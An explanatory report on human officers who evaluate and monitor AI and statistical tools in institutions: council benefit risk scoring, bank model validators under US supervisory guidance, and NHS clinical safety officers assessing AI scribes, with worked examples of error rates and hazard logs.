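# Human officers who evaluate and monitor AI tools in institutions

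## Who checks an AI tool, and when

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their decisions usually assign someone to check it. This may be a bank specialist who tests credit models, a hospital clinician accountable for software safety, or a senior AI official in a government agency. A newer role is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. These people differ greatly in what they examine and how much they can do about what they find.

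Some local councils in England, for example, use software to decide how closely to check claims for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The software gives each new claim a low, medium or high risk score, and staff apply heavier checks to the claims that score high. Councils call this risk-based verification. Reading Borough Council adopted it in June 2010 on the recommendation of the national benefits department, according to the minutes in the council's *Housing Benefit & Council Tax Support Scheme*.

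Suppose a council buys such a tool from a software company. The company is the developer, the organisation that builds the tool. The council is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. People can check the tool at several points between the purchase and the thousandth claim, and different people do so at each point.

### Before use

The first check is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing and reviewing the tool before anyone relies on it. An oversight officer is a named person inside the institution who evaluates a tool before use or answers for its risks afterwards. Such an officer would want to know how often the tool's scores are wrong, and for whom.

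Suppose the council has 10,000 claims, and 500 of them contain an error. The tool gives a high score to 400 of the claims with errors and to 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Staff now have 1,350 claims to investigate, of which about 30 per cent contain an error. The 950 claimants whose claims were correct face unnecessary questions and perhaps a late payment. The remaining 100 claims with errors pass with light checks.

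Someone with authority over the service should decide whether those numbers are good enough. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an accountable person to use a tool despite its known remaining risks. Cherwell, a district in Oxfordshire, has a procedure that comes close. Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) contains a report by the council's assistant director of finance, which asked a committee of councillors to approve the scheme for another year. The decision notice in Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2026) records that the committee approved the following year's policy on 18 March 2026. Such a vote accepts a risk only if the paper given to the councillors included figures like the 950 and the 100, rather than just a description of the procedure.

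Evaluators can also measure the wrong thing. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, contains several warnings about this. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review which found that evaluators mostly examine the model without the people and setting around it. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed to a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only for race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why the law left out disability, she said, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

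### During use

Diane Staheli of the White House science office pointed out at the same workshop that evaluation before use also gives the institution a baseline, a record of how the tool should behave. Somebody can later compare this record with how the tool does behave. That comparison is operational monitoring, the checking of a tool's behaviour and effects while it is in use.

Much of monitoring is dealing with alerts. An alert is a report, produced by software or by the AI itself, that something may need a person's attention. Passing an alert to someone with more authority is called escalation. In the benefits office, a clerk might escalate to the benefits manager, and the manager to the finance director. But a high risk score is an alert about a claimant, not about a fault in the tool. A scoring tool does not normally report its own faults unless its developer has built in a way to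 do so. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the body that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns deployers against assuming that a system will hand a difficult case to a person. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue without referring the case to anyone.

So institutions tend to learn of faults in other ways. North Tyneside council stopped using a claim-checking system from the company TransUnion after the system wrongly rated low-risk claims as high-risk and delayed payments to an unknown number of people, according to an older press report, News Sniffer's *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions*. Complaints are more likely to reveal late payments than overpayments, because someone who receives too much after a faulty claim goes through has little reason to complain. Some groups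 may also complain less than others. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of what AI auditing can learn from older kinds of audit, cites evidence that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems in their streets. If benefit claimants do the same, an office that waits for complaints will hear least from some of the people with the most at stake.

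Staff can look for errors the tool missed by drawing a random sample of the claims it scored low and checking them in full. With the invented figures above, a sample of 500 from the 8,650 low-scored claims should contain about six errors, and a jump to twenty would be worth escalating. But, as the EDPS stresses, sampling finds mistakes only after they have taken effect.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends every council a monthly file with a risk score for each live housing benefit claim. The DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025) lists a payment to councils of £26.44 for each full review of a case, and 368,104 planned reviews across the country for the year. Councils need not follow the order of the scores and may use local knowledge to pick cases. Yet the department wants staff to log each of these reviews as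 a referral for a high risk score, even where they found the case in some other way, so no one could tell from the codes alone whether the score or the clerk had found an error. A department team checks the councils' work by monitoring how many reviews each one completes and what changes result. Checking the score itself would require comparing high-scoring cases with low-scoring ones.

### From outside

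Everyone mentioned so far works for the council, the supplier or the department that provides the money and the scores. A third job is that of independent monitor, a person or body that watches an AI tool or its maker and does not answer to those who build or profit from the tool. For a benefits tool, the monitor might be a public auditor, a regulator or a campaign group.

Auditors classify audits by how independent the auditor is from the company being audited, and Raji and colleagues set out three types. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner, such as a public body buying the software, tests the product or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent party comes in specifically to do the audit. Raji and colleagues think a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party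 audit" when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences afterwards.

Outsiders are usually limited by what they can access. A council officer can open any claim file, while a campaign group may have to work from whatever documents it can obtain. A technology company can withhold documents and also try to stop the research. Researchers at New York University who studied how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order, one of several such cases that Raji and colleagues list.

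### Why a person's presence is not yet oversight

In the benefits office, a clerk looks at every claim with a high score before anything happens to the claimant. The clerk may still defer to the score because of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. With the figures above, a clerk who treated a high score as proof of a faulty claim would be wrong about seven times in ten.

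The bias has causes besides laziness. A score shapes how a clerk sees a case before they have read it, and a clerk who overrules the machine takes a personal risk if it turns out to be right. Experiments have found the effect even in experienced specialists, such as radiologists reading mammograms. It is harder to establish in the field. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of further domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS is right to report this figure with some caution, because officers would also agree with a tool that often if it were nearly always right. To separate bias from well-placed trust, an auditor has to look at the cases in which the tool was wrong and count how often the officers noticed.

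An overseer needs more than attention. The EDPS adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have a means of intervening, have the relevant information, be free in practice to overrule the system, and have intentions that fit the role. Each of these conditions has gone unmet in real offices.

Officers may be unable to intervene because the software or the rules do not allow it. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, published the profiles behind one council scoring system. Single men under 25 with no job and little capital were likely to score low, and couples aged 35 to 54 were likely to score high. Council officers could raise a score, which made a claim more suspect, but could not lower one that looked wrong.

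Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Poland's public employment offices could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. But they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule it, and the system presented its results in ways that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, the problem was one of intentions. Staff could in theory have stopped a wrong notice, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed them through without a proper review. Both accounts come from the EDPS. Adding another reviewer under the same conditions would not have helped in either case.

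Some changes to the work help, or at least have a sensible rationale. A clerk can record a judgement before seeing the score, and two people can assess the same case without knowing each other's answer. Airport security managers plant fake images of weapons in the X-ray stream to keep screeners alert, and a benefits office could similarly plant faulty scores. These changes don't fix a poor tool, though. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, since a person can still act before an output takes effect, but it warns that deployers who count on that person may test too little beforehand.

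Arthur D. Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that somebody must have the power to suspend an AI tool and must accept responsibility when it goes wrong. The same officer should have both, because one who is responsible for a tool but cannot suspend it is mainly there to take the blame.

### Seven questions about a checker

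Job titles reveal little about any of this. Seven questions reveal more, and they work as well for a bank's model validator as for an outside evaluator at an AI company:

1. Who appoints the checker?
2. Who pays them?
3. Who can remove them?
4. To whom do they report?
5. What can they see?
6. Who controls what they publish?
7. Can they stop the tool?

The best evidence for the first two comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid those auditors themselves. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, describes a two-year experiment in which researchers took 473 plants and moved 233 of them to a new system. Auditors in the new system were randomly assigned to plants, received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced random re-checks of their readings. In the second year they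 also earned a bonus for accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants then polluted less.

Raji and colleagues cite this trial as evidence about the effect of who pays the auditor. It is, but the researchers changed how auditors were appointed, how they were paid and how their work was re-checked all at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. A smokestack reading also has a legal limit and a true value that a second auditor can measure. Many things people want to know about an AI tool have no legal limit or measurable true value, and a compromised auditor would probably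 be harder to catch in those cases.

The closest model for rules on removal, reporting, access and publication is the national public auditor, the office that examines a government's accounts. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), a standard adopted by INTOSAI, the international body of such offices, calls for the head of the office to have a long fixed term, protection from dismissal at will by ministers, and direct and unfettered access to documents. The auditor reports to the legislature or another suitable body, and decides what to include in a report and when to publish it. This last freedom is editorial control, the power to decide what a report concludes and what readers see. A company without full editorial control may still have the right to redact, or remove material before publication. Redaction can be harmless, as with a password or a trade secret, or it can remove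 the substance of the report.

The declaration also contains an admission that no national audit office currently meets all of its detailed provisions. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and some of the qualities people want in a checker conflict with each other. Long tenure protects auditors from retaliation, but it also lets them grow familiar with the bodies they audit. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that Raji and colleagues discuss, auditors were more lenient towards plants they had inspected before. Compulsory rotation would address this, but the new auditor would lack what the previous one had learned about the plant. The power to stop a tool also conflicts with distance from it. INTOSAI wants auditors to take no part in managing the bodies they audit, and someone who can halt a benefits system is, to some extent, managing it. An oversight officer inside the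 council may be well placed to halt the system but not to publish an honest account of why.

A checker can therefore do well on one question and badly on another. When the US Food and Drug Administration audits a clinical trial, it chooses and pays the auditor, who can visit the site and read patient records, but the survey by Raji and colleagues shows no duty to publish the result. Under California's rules for checking greenhouse gas reports, the company chooses and pays the verifier, though it must change verifiers periodically and disclose the findings.

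HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired an outside consultancy, ORCAA, to audit its product. ORCAA was formally independent, since its staff were not HireVue employees, but HireVue commissioned the audit, controlled its scope and announced the results through its own publicity channels. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

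## Independent model validators in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what interest to charge and how much money to hold against losses. Model validators are specialists who test these models but did not build them. Most work for the same bank as the developers, so validation is usually a first-party check. American bank supervisors have nevertheless relied on it for fifteen years, and have written in some detail about how one employee can criticise another's work and be heard.

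The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance for examining credit scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued much broader guidance, usually known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later adopted it.

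The FDIC's version of the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) gives the reasons for the guidance. Banks had begun to apply models to more complex products and more ambitious questions, such as the risk of the whole enterprise. A model could do harm if it contained an error, or if it was sound but used for the wrong purpose. The guidance was not law, but the agencies wrote of "supervisory expectations", and banks knew that examiners would consider them.

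### Effective challenge

The main idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge". In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve defined this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

The FDIC considers a validator's incentives to look for faults stronger when the validator is well separated from the developers and when the bank's pay and culture support criticism. A validator whose bonus depends on models going live on time has a reason to pass them. Competence is the technical skill to follow a model and criticise it. Even a skilled and honest validator needs influence to get faults fixed, and this comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers.

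The FDIC welcomes questions about a model from its users, such as the lending department, but doesn't think they are enough without an independent check. Users also want a good model, but they concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and they are less likely to object to an error in their favour. Loan officers complain when a model overstates customers' risk, because they lose sales. If it understates the risk, they sell more loans, and the losses may not appear for a year or two. Meanwhile the department may take its good results as evidence that the model works.

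### What the validator examines

The current guidance, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To judge conceptual soundness, the validator reads the developers' documentation and asks why they chose their data, assumptions and method. For a loan model, the validator would ask whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's current applicants. The data also normally lack repayment records for people the bank turned down, so the validator would ask how the developers dealt with that. When a model is too complicated to assess from theory, the validator can compare its results with those of another model, or use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to the output.

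Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in customers, products or the economy since the model's approval have made it less reliable. Both work better when the bank has decided in advance how large an error it will tolerate.

The validator records faults as findings, and the bank tracks the responses. A validator may also recommend conditions, such as a ban on using the model for a particular kind of loan. Validation normally comes before first use, but the Federal Reserve allows for exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Using a model before validation also calls for formal acceptance of the risk.

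The amount of validation work depends on what the agencies call materiality, which combines the size of the business that relies on a model with the importance of the model's purpose. A model that sets reserves for a bank's whole mortgage book deserves months of work. For a minor model, the bank may do little more than list it and occasionally check that it is still minor.

### A model that predicted 400 defaults

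Suppose a model predicts that 4 per cent of 10,000 loans will default within a year. That is 400 loans, and 550 default. The validator first asks whether chance could explain the difference. If each loan defaults independently with a probability of 4 per cent, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 19.6$$

The gap of 150 is about 7.7 standard deviations, and chance alone would almost never produce one that large.

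This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that loans default independently. Borrowers live in the same economy, and when a large employer closes, many of them fall behind together. If the defaults of any two loans had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 197, and a gap of 150 would be unremarkable. From the figure of 7.7, the validator can rule out bad luck spread across unrelated borrowers, but can't tell whether the cause was a poor model or a bad year.

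The validator next checks the count. The bank may have started to record a default after 60 days of missed payments instead of 90, in which case the count uses a different definition of default from the model's. If the count is right, the validator splits the loans into groups. Suppose 8,000 of them came through branches, where the model predicted 320 defaults and 330 occurred. The other 2,000 came through an online broker that the bank took on recently, where the model predicted 80 and 220 occurred.

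Defaults on the branch loans are well within the range of chance. The broker loans defaulted at a rate of 11 per cent, which is 16 standard deviations above the expected rate even though the group is small. A recession would probably have hurt the branch customers as well, so it is more likely that the developers built the model on branch customers and the bank then used it on different people. In its version of the 2011 guidance, the FDIC warned about banks that apply existing models to new products or markets.

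The validator would write a finding that the model does not fit broker loans, and would recommend that the lending department stop using it for new broker applications until the developers have rebuilt it. For existing broker loans, the bank could use an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, and set aside money for a default rate of 11 per cent. The validator should also ask who approved extending the model to the broker's loans and on what analysis. If default rates in both groups had instead been about 38 per cent above the prediction, and the model still ranked risky borrowers above safe ones, recalibrating it by raising all the predicted rates might be enough.

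The bank could have found this out after one quarter. If defaults were spread evenly over the year, there would have been about 138 in the first quarter, compared with the 100 the model implied. Assuming again that defaults are independent, that is nearly four standard deviations too many, which is good reason to escalate.

It is less clear whether the lending department has to obey the validator. The FDIC's text included "the authority to restrict model usage" in good governance, and the 2026 guidance calls for challengers with enough standing to bring about change, but neither gives the validator a veto. Whether a validator can stop a model therefore depends on the bank's policy and on whether senior managers back the validator when a profitable product is at stake.

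### What changed in 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The agencies kept effective challenge, which still calls for expertise, independence and influence. But they dropped the passages about pay and about the weakness of challenge from users, and now describe users' questions simply as useful feedback. They also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This has some merit, since a tough reviewer who sits beside the developers is worth more than a separate department that approves everything. But rigour is much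 harder for an examiner to verify than separation, which can be checked on an organisation chart.

The guidance is also narrower and weaker. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, explains that supervisors will criticize a bank only where insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or violations of law.

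In a footnote, it also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these tools themselves. More conventional machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications, remains covered.

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI, and does not imply that banks are using machines cleverer than people. In *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown notes that this is the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, and that its wording is permissive, listing things a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

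In its framework, the OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance may not cover that agent, because its definition of a model excludes software that only follows fixed rules. The OCC suggests "more independent validation" for uses with higher consequences. According to a footnote, the agency prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

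Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, alongside federal supervisors or instead of them, and that the state agencies' umbrella group published its own AI questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority also asks for independent validation in SS1/23, its 2023 statement of principles. It wants a named senior manager to answer for model risk across the bank, while the American agencies only recommend clear responsibilities.

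### Language models from a vendor

Many banks buy their language models or get them inside another company's software. There is little evidence on how validators cope with these models, and most of it comes from supervisors and law firms describing the difficulties. It does not show how often validators catch a serious fault.

Validators have long had limited access to the details of models their banks buy. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design and check its performance. The vendor may also not have built the language model in its software. A validator may have nobody to ask about the model if the bank has no contract with the company that supplies it, and National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes banks that might unknowingly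 depend on such a supplier.

Language models bought from vendors can also change after the validator has approved them. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that vendors may modify the underlying model or add agents without any change to the bank's contractual protections. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), reads the OCC as recognising that validation at a single point in time may not be enough. The same input can produce different outputs, and a new prompt can alter the system's behaviour as much as a new version.

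A validator can still learn a good deal by testing a model from outside. Suppose a bank buys a language model to flag customer complaints that allege discrimination. The validator collects 500 old complaints, and experienced staff agree that 50 of them allege discrimination. The model finds 47 of the 50. After the vendor updates the model, the validator repeats the test, and the model finds 38. Several runs on each version would show whether the drop was more than random variation. But a validator who didn't know about the update would have had no reason to repeat the test, so a contract that requires notice of changes may matter as much as the test.

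The OCC's framework also mentions adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system fail, and the use of one language model to judge another's answers. The second method can cover thousands of outputs, but someone then has to validate the judging model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of such work to how the system is used. A bank could equally read this as allowing less independence or calling for more.

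### Who checks the validators

Validators are still employees of the bank, which appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them. The guidance does not call for the bank to publish their findings. Separating validators from the developers makes them more independent, but both groups ultimately report to managers who want the bank to make money.

The usual reply is that other people, including internal auditors, check the validators. Auditors assess whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but they do not normally repeat the validation. In the loan example, an auditor would ask whether anyone had answered the finding about broker loans and whether the lending department had stopped using the model for them, without re-examining the standard deviation. These checks are useful, but the bank pays its auditors too, and the 2026 guidance describes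 their role only for banks that include them in model risk management.

Bank examiners are more independent than a bank's own model validators, because they work for the government and the bank cannot dismiss them. Resident examiners work at a single large bank for long periods, so they can follow a dispute over a model as it develops. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely.

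Bank supervisors have begun to ask about AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites people familiar with the examinations who said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had "kill switches". By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the agencies were also asking who approves the actions of AI agents and whether the bank can trace an agent's decisions afterwards. As of June, the supervisors were gathering information and had not moved to restrict particular uses. Both reports depend on unnamed sources, and outsiders have few other ways to learn what examiners ask or find.

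An examiner who spends years at the same bank may grow lenient, as the supplier auditors did with plants they had inspected before. Examiners also have less to enforce than the reply implies. Their formal tool is a "matter requiring attention", a finding that the bank has to address. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that a departure from the OCC's framework is not enough alone to justify one, and the April guidance also rules out criticism solely for non-compliance. An examiner who learns that a bank ignored its validator must therefore connect this to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. That may be fairly easy when the model makes credit decisions or screens for money laundering, because binding laws already cover both. It will be harder with a tool that summarises documents for staff, and there the validator may have to rely on the bank's own managers.

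## Clinical safety officers in the English health service

In England's National Health Service (NHS), a clinical safety officer is a doctor, nurse or other registered clinician who assesses how a piece of software could harm patients. Some work for the companies that make the software and others for the hospitals that use it. An officer should sign off the software before any patient depends on it, but NHS organisations use thousands of tools with no record of a sign-off.

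### Two standards, two officers

DCB0129 is the safety standard for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 is the one for hospitals, general practices and other organisations that deploy it. Both standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

The manufacturer's officer assesses the product in general, and the deployer's officer assesses it where staff will use it. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one safety assessment for all its customers, while each hospital has to produce its own, even if a hundred others already use the product.

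Officers must currently be registered health or care professionals, a group that includes social workers. They also need clinical experience and training in clinical risk management for health software, according to Medilink's *So… Why Do I Need a Clinical Safety Officer?*, an industry account of the role. NHS England describes the job as reviewing the risks, making sure someone deals with them before deployment, and giving "clinical sign-off" that staff can use the technology safely. Officers can do little beyond reviewing documents if they first hear of a product a week before launch.

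NHS England calls both standards mandatory, but the law only requires NHS bodies to "have regard to" the current versions, which means taking them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. Parliament has since changed the duty for such standards to "must comply", from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, and the older duty applies until then.

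### An omitted drug allergy

AI scribes listen to consultations, transcribe them and draft clinicians' notes. Many can also write referral letters or suggest the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists hazards including missing information, patients' hypothetical remarks recorded as diagnoses, and automation bias among the clinicians who check the drafts.

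The officer enters each hazard in a hazard log, a table of the ways the software could contribute to harm. One entry might be that the scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned.

The officer first rates severity. The safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from the health service's advice line, contains a severity scale on which the death of one patient is "major" and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". An allergic reaction to penicillin can kill, so the officer chooses major. The officer could also argue for catastrophic, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Oskrochi and colleagues give the example of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator with a coding error that meant clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients again.

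Likelihood is harder to estimate, and the figures in this example are invented. An outpatient department uses the scribe in 50,000 consultations a year. In 2,000 of them, the patient mentions a drug allergy that is not yet in the hospital's records. The scribe omits the allergy from 2 per cent of those notes, or 40 a year. Nurses and pharmacists also ask about allergies, so perhaps one in 20 of these patients, or two a year, later receives the drug. Most of them would survive, so combining this number with a severity based on death is cautious.

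A risk matrix combines severity and likelihood into one rating. Hospitals have their own versions for all kinds of risk, and Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Risk rating Score Guide Matrix* (2023) is based on multiplying the two scores, with 4 for a major consequence and 5 for a catastrophic one. Suppose the department does the same, and gives a likelihood of 4 to anything it expects at least once a year, 3 to anything it expects every one to five years, and 2 to rarer events. The omitted allergy would score 4 × 4 = 16.

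The officer then asks for controls. The supplier adds a compulsory allergy heading to the note, which cuts omissions to 0.5 per cent, or 10 a year. Clinicians must also confirm the allergy line before they sign, and they notice four in five of the remaining omissions. Two faulty notes a year now enter the records, and a patient receives the wrong drug about once in ten years. The severity stays at 4 because the reaction would be no milder, but the likelihood falls to 2.

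| Hazard log column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible causes | Noise or an unfamiliar accent; the summary drops a detail |
| Possible harm | A clinician prescribes the drug and the patient has a severe reaction |
| Existing controls | Nurses and pharmacists ask about allergies |
| Initial clinical risk | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Added controls | Compulsory allergy heading; clinician confirms the allergy line |
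| Remaining risk | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The lower rating depends heavily on how well clinicians check the notes. If they notice only one omission in five, eight faulty notes a year get through, and a patient receives the wrong drug every two and a half years. The likelihood is then 3 and the score is 12. One in five may be realistic, because a missing line is harder to spot than a wrong word, and clinicians may become less skilled at writing notes as they write fewer of them.

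People disagree about even the first risk rating. NHS England's hazard log template has columns headed "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls". Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that people interpret them in many ways. In the example, the initial score already takes account of the nurses' and pharmacists' questions. An officer who left those out would estimate more injured patients at the start and so seem to have achieved a larger reduction.

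The clinical safety case is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, together with the evidence for it. The method comes from the nuclear industry, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (2022). The people responsible for a product have to show that they have understood and dealt with the relevant risks, not just that it meets a technical specification. For the allergy, the safety case might state that the risk is acceptable in adult outpatient clinics as long as clinicians confirm the allergy line. It would need test results to support the 0.5 per cent figure and an audit of signed notes to support the four-in-five figure. The officer signs off the clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence.

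A short trial is unlikely to provide that evidence. NHS England allows scribe pilots to run for up to four months and does not exempt them from the standards. If the department tries the scribe in a tenth of its clinics for that long, patients will mention a new allergy in about 67 consultations. A scribe that still omitted 2 per cent of allergies would have about a one in four chance of recording all 67. The officer would learn more from several hundred scripted consultations that each include an allergy.

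### After go-live

Both officers still have work to do once staff are using the scribe. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to reassess the risks when it changes the product or hears of an incident. DCB0160 requires the hospital to consider the risks of everyday use, updates and eventually switching the product off.

A clinician who finds a missing allergy should report it in the hospital's incident system, which sends reports to the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. If the scribe is a medical device, the hospital should also report it to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). NHS England also tells hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's.

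Incident reports will miss most omissions because people can only report the ones they notice. A random audit is not much better. In a sample of 200 notes from the hypothetical department, about eight would come from consultations with a new allergy. If an update raised the omission rate to 5 per cent, about two audits in three would find no omissions.

The officer could instead search the transcripts for words such as "allergic" and compare those consultations with the signed notes. In 300 consultations with a new allergy, an omission rate of 5 per cent would produce about 15 omissions, compared with one or two before the update. This only works if the hospital keeps the transcripts. It would also miss cases where the scribe transcribed the patient's words wrongly, so someone would have to listen to a sample of recordings.

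Hospitals, like banks, have trouble with suppliers that change a model after approval. In a 2026 letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England and the MHRA advise boards to secure contractual rights to manage such changes, including "at AI model update milestones". The officer can then repeat the tests, correct the hazard log and decide whether the earlier sign-off is still valid. Concentric's *DCB0160 clinical safety case report*, a software supplier's template for its customers, provides for a team to repeat the hazard analysis at least once a year. Annual analysis is too infrequent for a language model that changes every few months, unless each update also prompts a review.

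### Warnings about scribes

NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, telling organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). By June it was clear that many had not. Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, wrote that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", sometimes as free trials, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reported that he told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards.

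Free trials are a particular problem because a clinician can start one without going through procurement, where a safety officer would normally hear about a new product. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) reports that many clinicians did not know they had any legal obligations.

NHS England has since opened a registry of scribe suppliers. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It does not test their products or endorse any of the suppliers. The hospital's officer still has to read the supplier's safety case and write one for the hospital.

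The June 2025 letter also told NHS bodies that any scribe that summarises consultations must be registered as a medical device, at least in Class I, the lowest risk class. In guidance of 29 July 2026, the MHRA instead said that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while those intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. A supplier can't avoid this classification with a disclaimer. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the example of a product with a button that generates possible diagnoses. The product is a device even if its label calls it purely administrative.

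DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. If it is not, the two safety officers now do most of the clinical checking. Patients may not have lost much protection before launch, since manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves. They may lose more after launch, because device manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products in use, while monitoring of other scribes is likely to depend more on the hospital and on what the supplier does under DCB0129.

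### Tools without documents

No central body monitors whether organisations follow the standards. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital tools they used and how many had safety case reports under each standard. The 178 organisations that provided figures reported 14,747 deployments. Among the tools with assurance information, 17 per cent had both reports, 13 per cent had one and 70 per cent had neither. In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of the tools had both.

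These figures cover all kinds of digital tools, and the study does not show how many AI scribes had the documents. A missing report also doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous or that nobody assessed it. The organisations seem to have counted in different ways, since one hospital trust reported three tools and another 1,115. A trust that listed only its best-documented systems would look better than one that listed everything. But the counting error would have to be very large for the true figure to be near full compliance rather than 17 per cent. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming" but was not surprised, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

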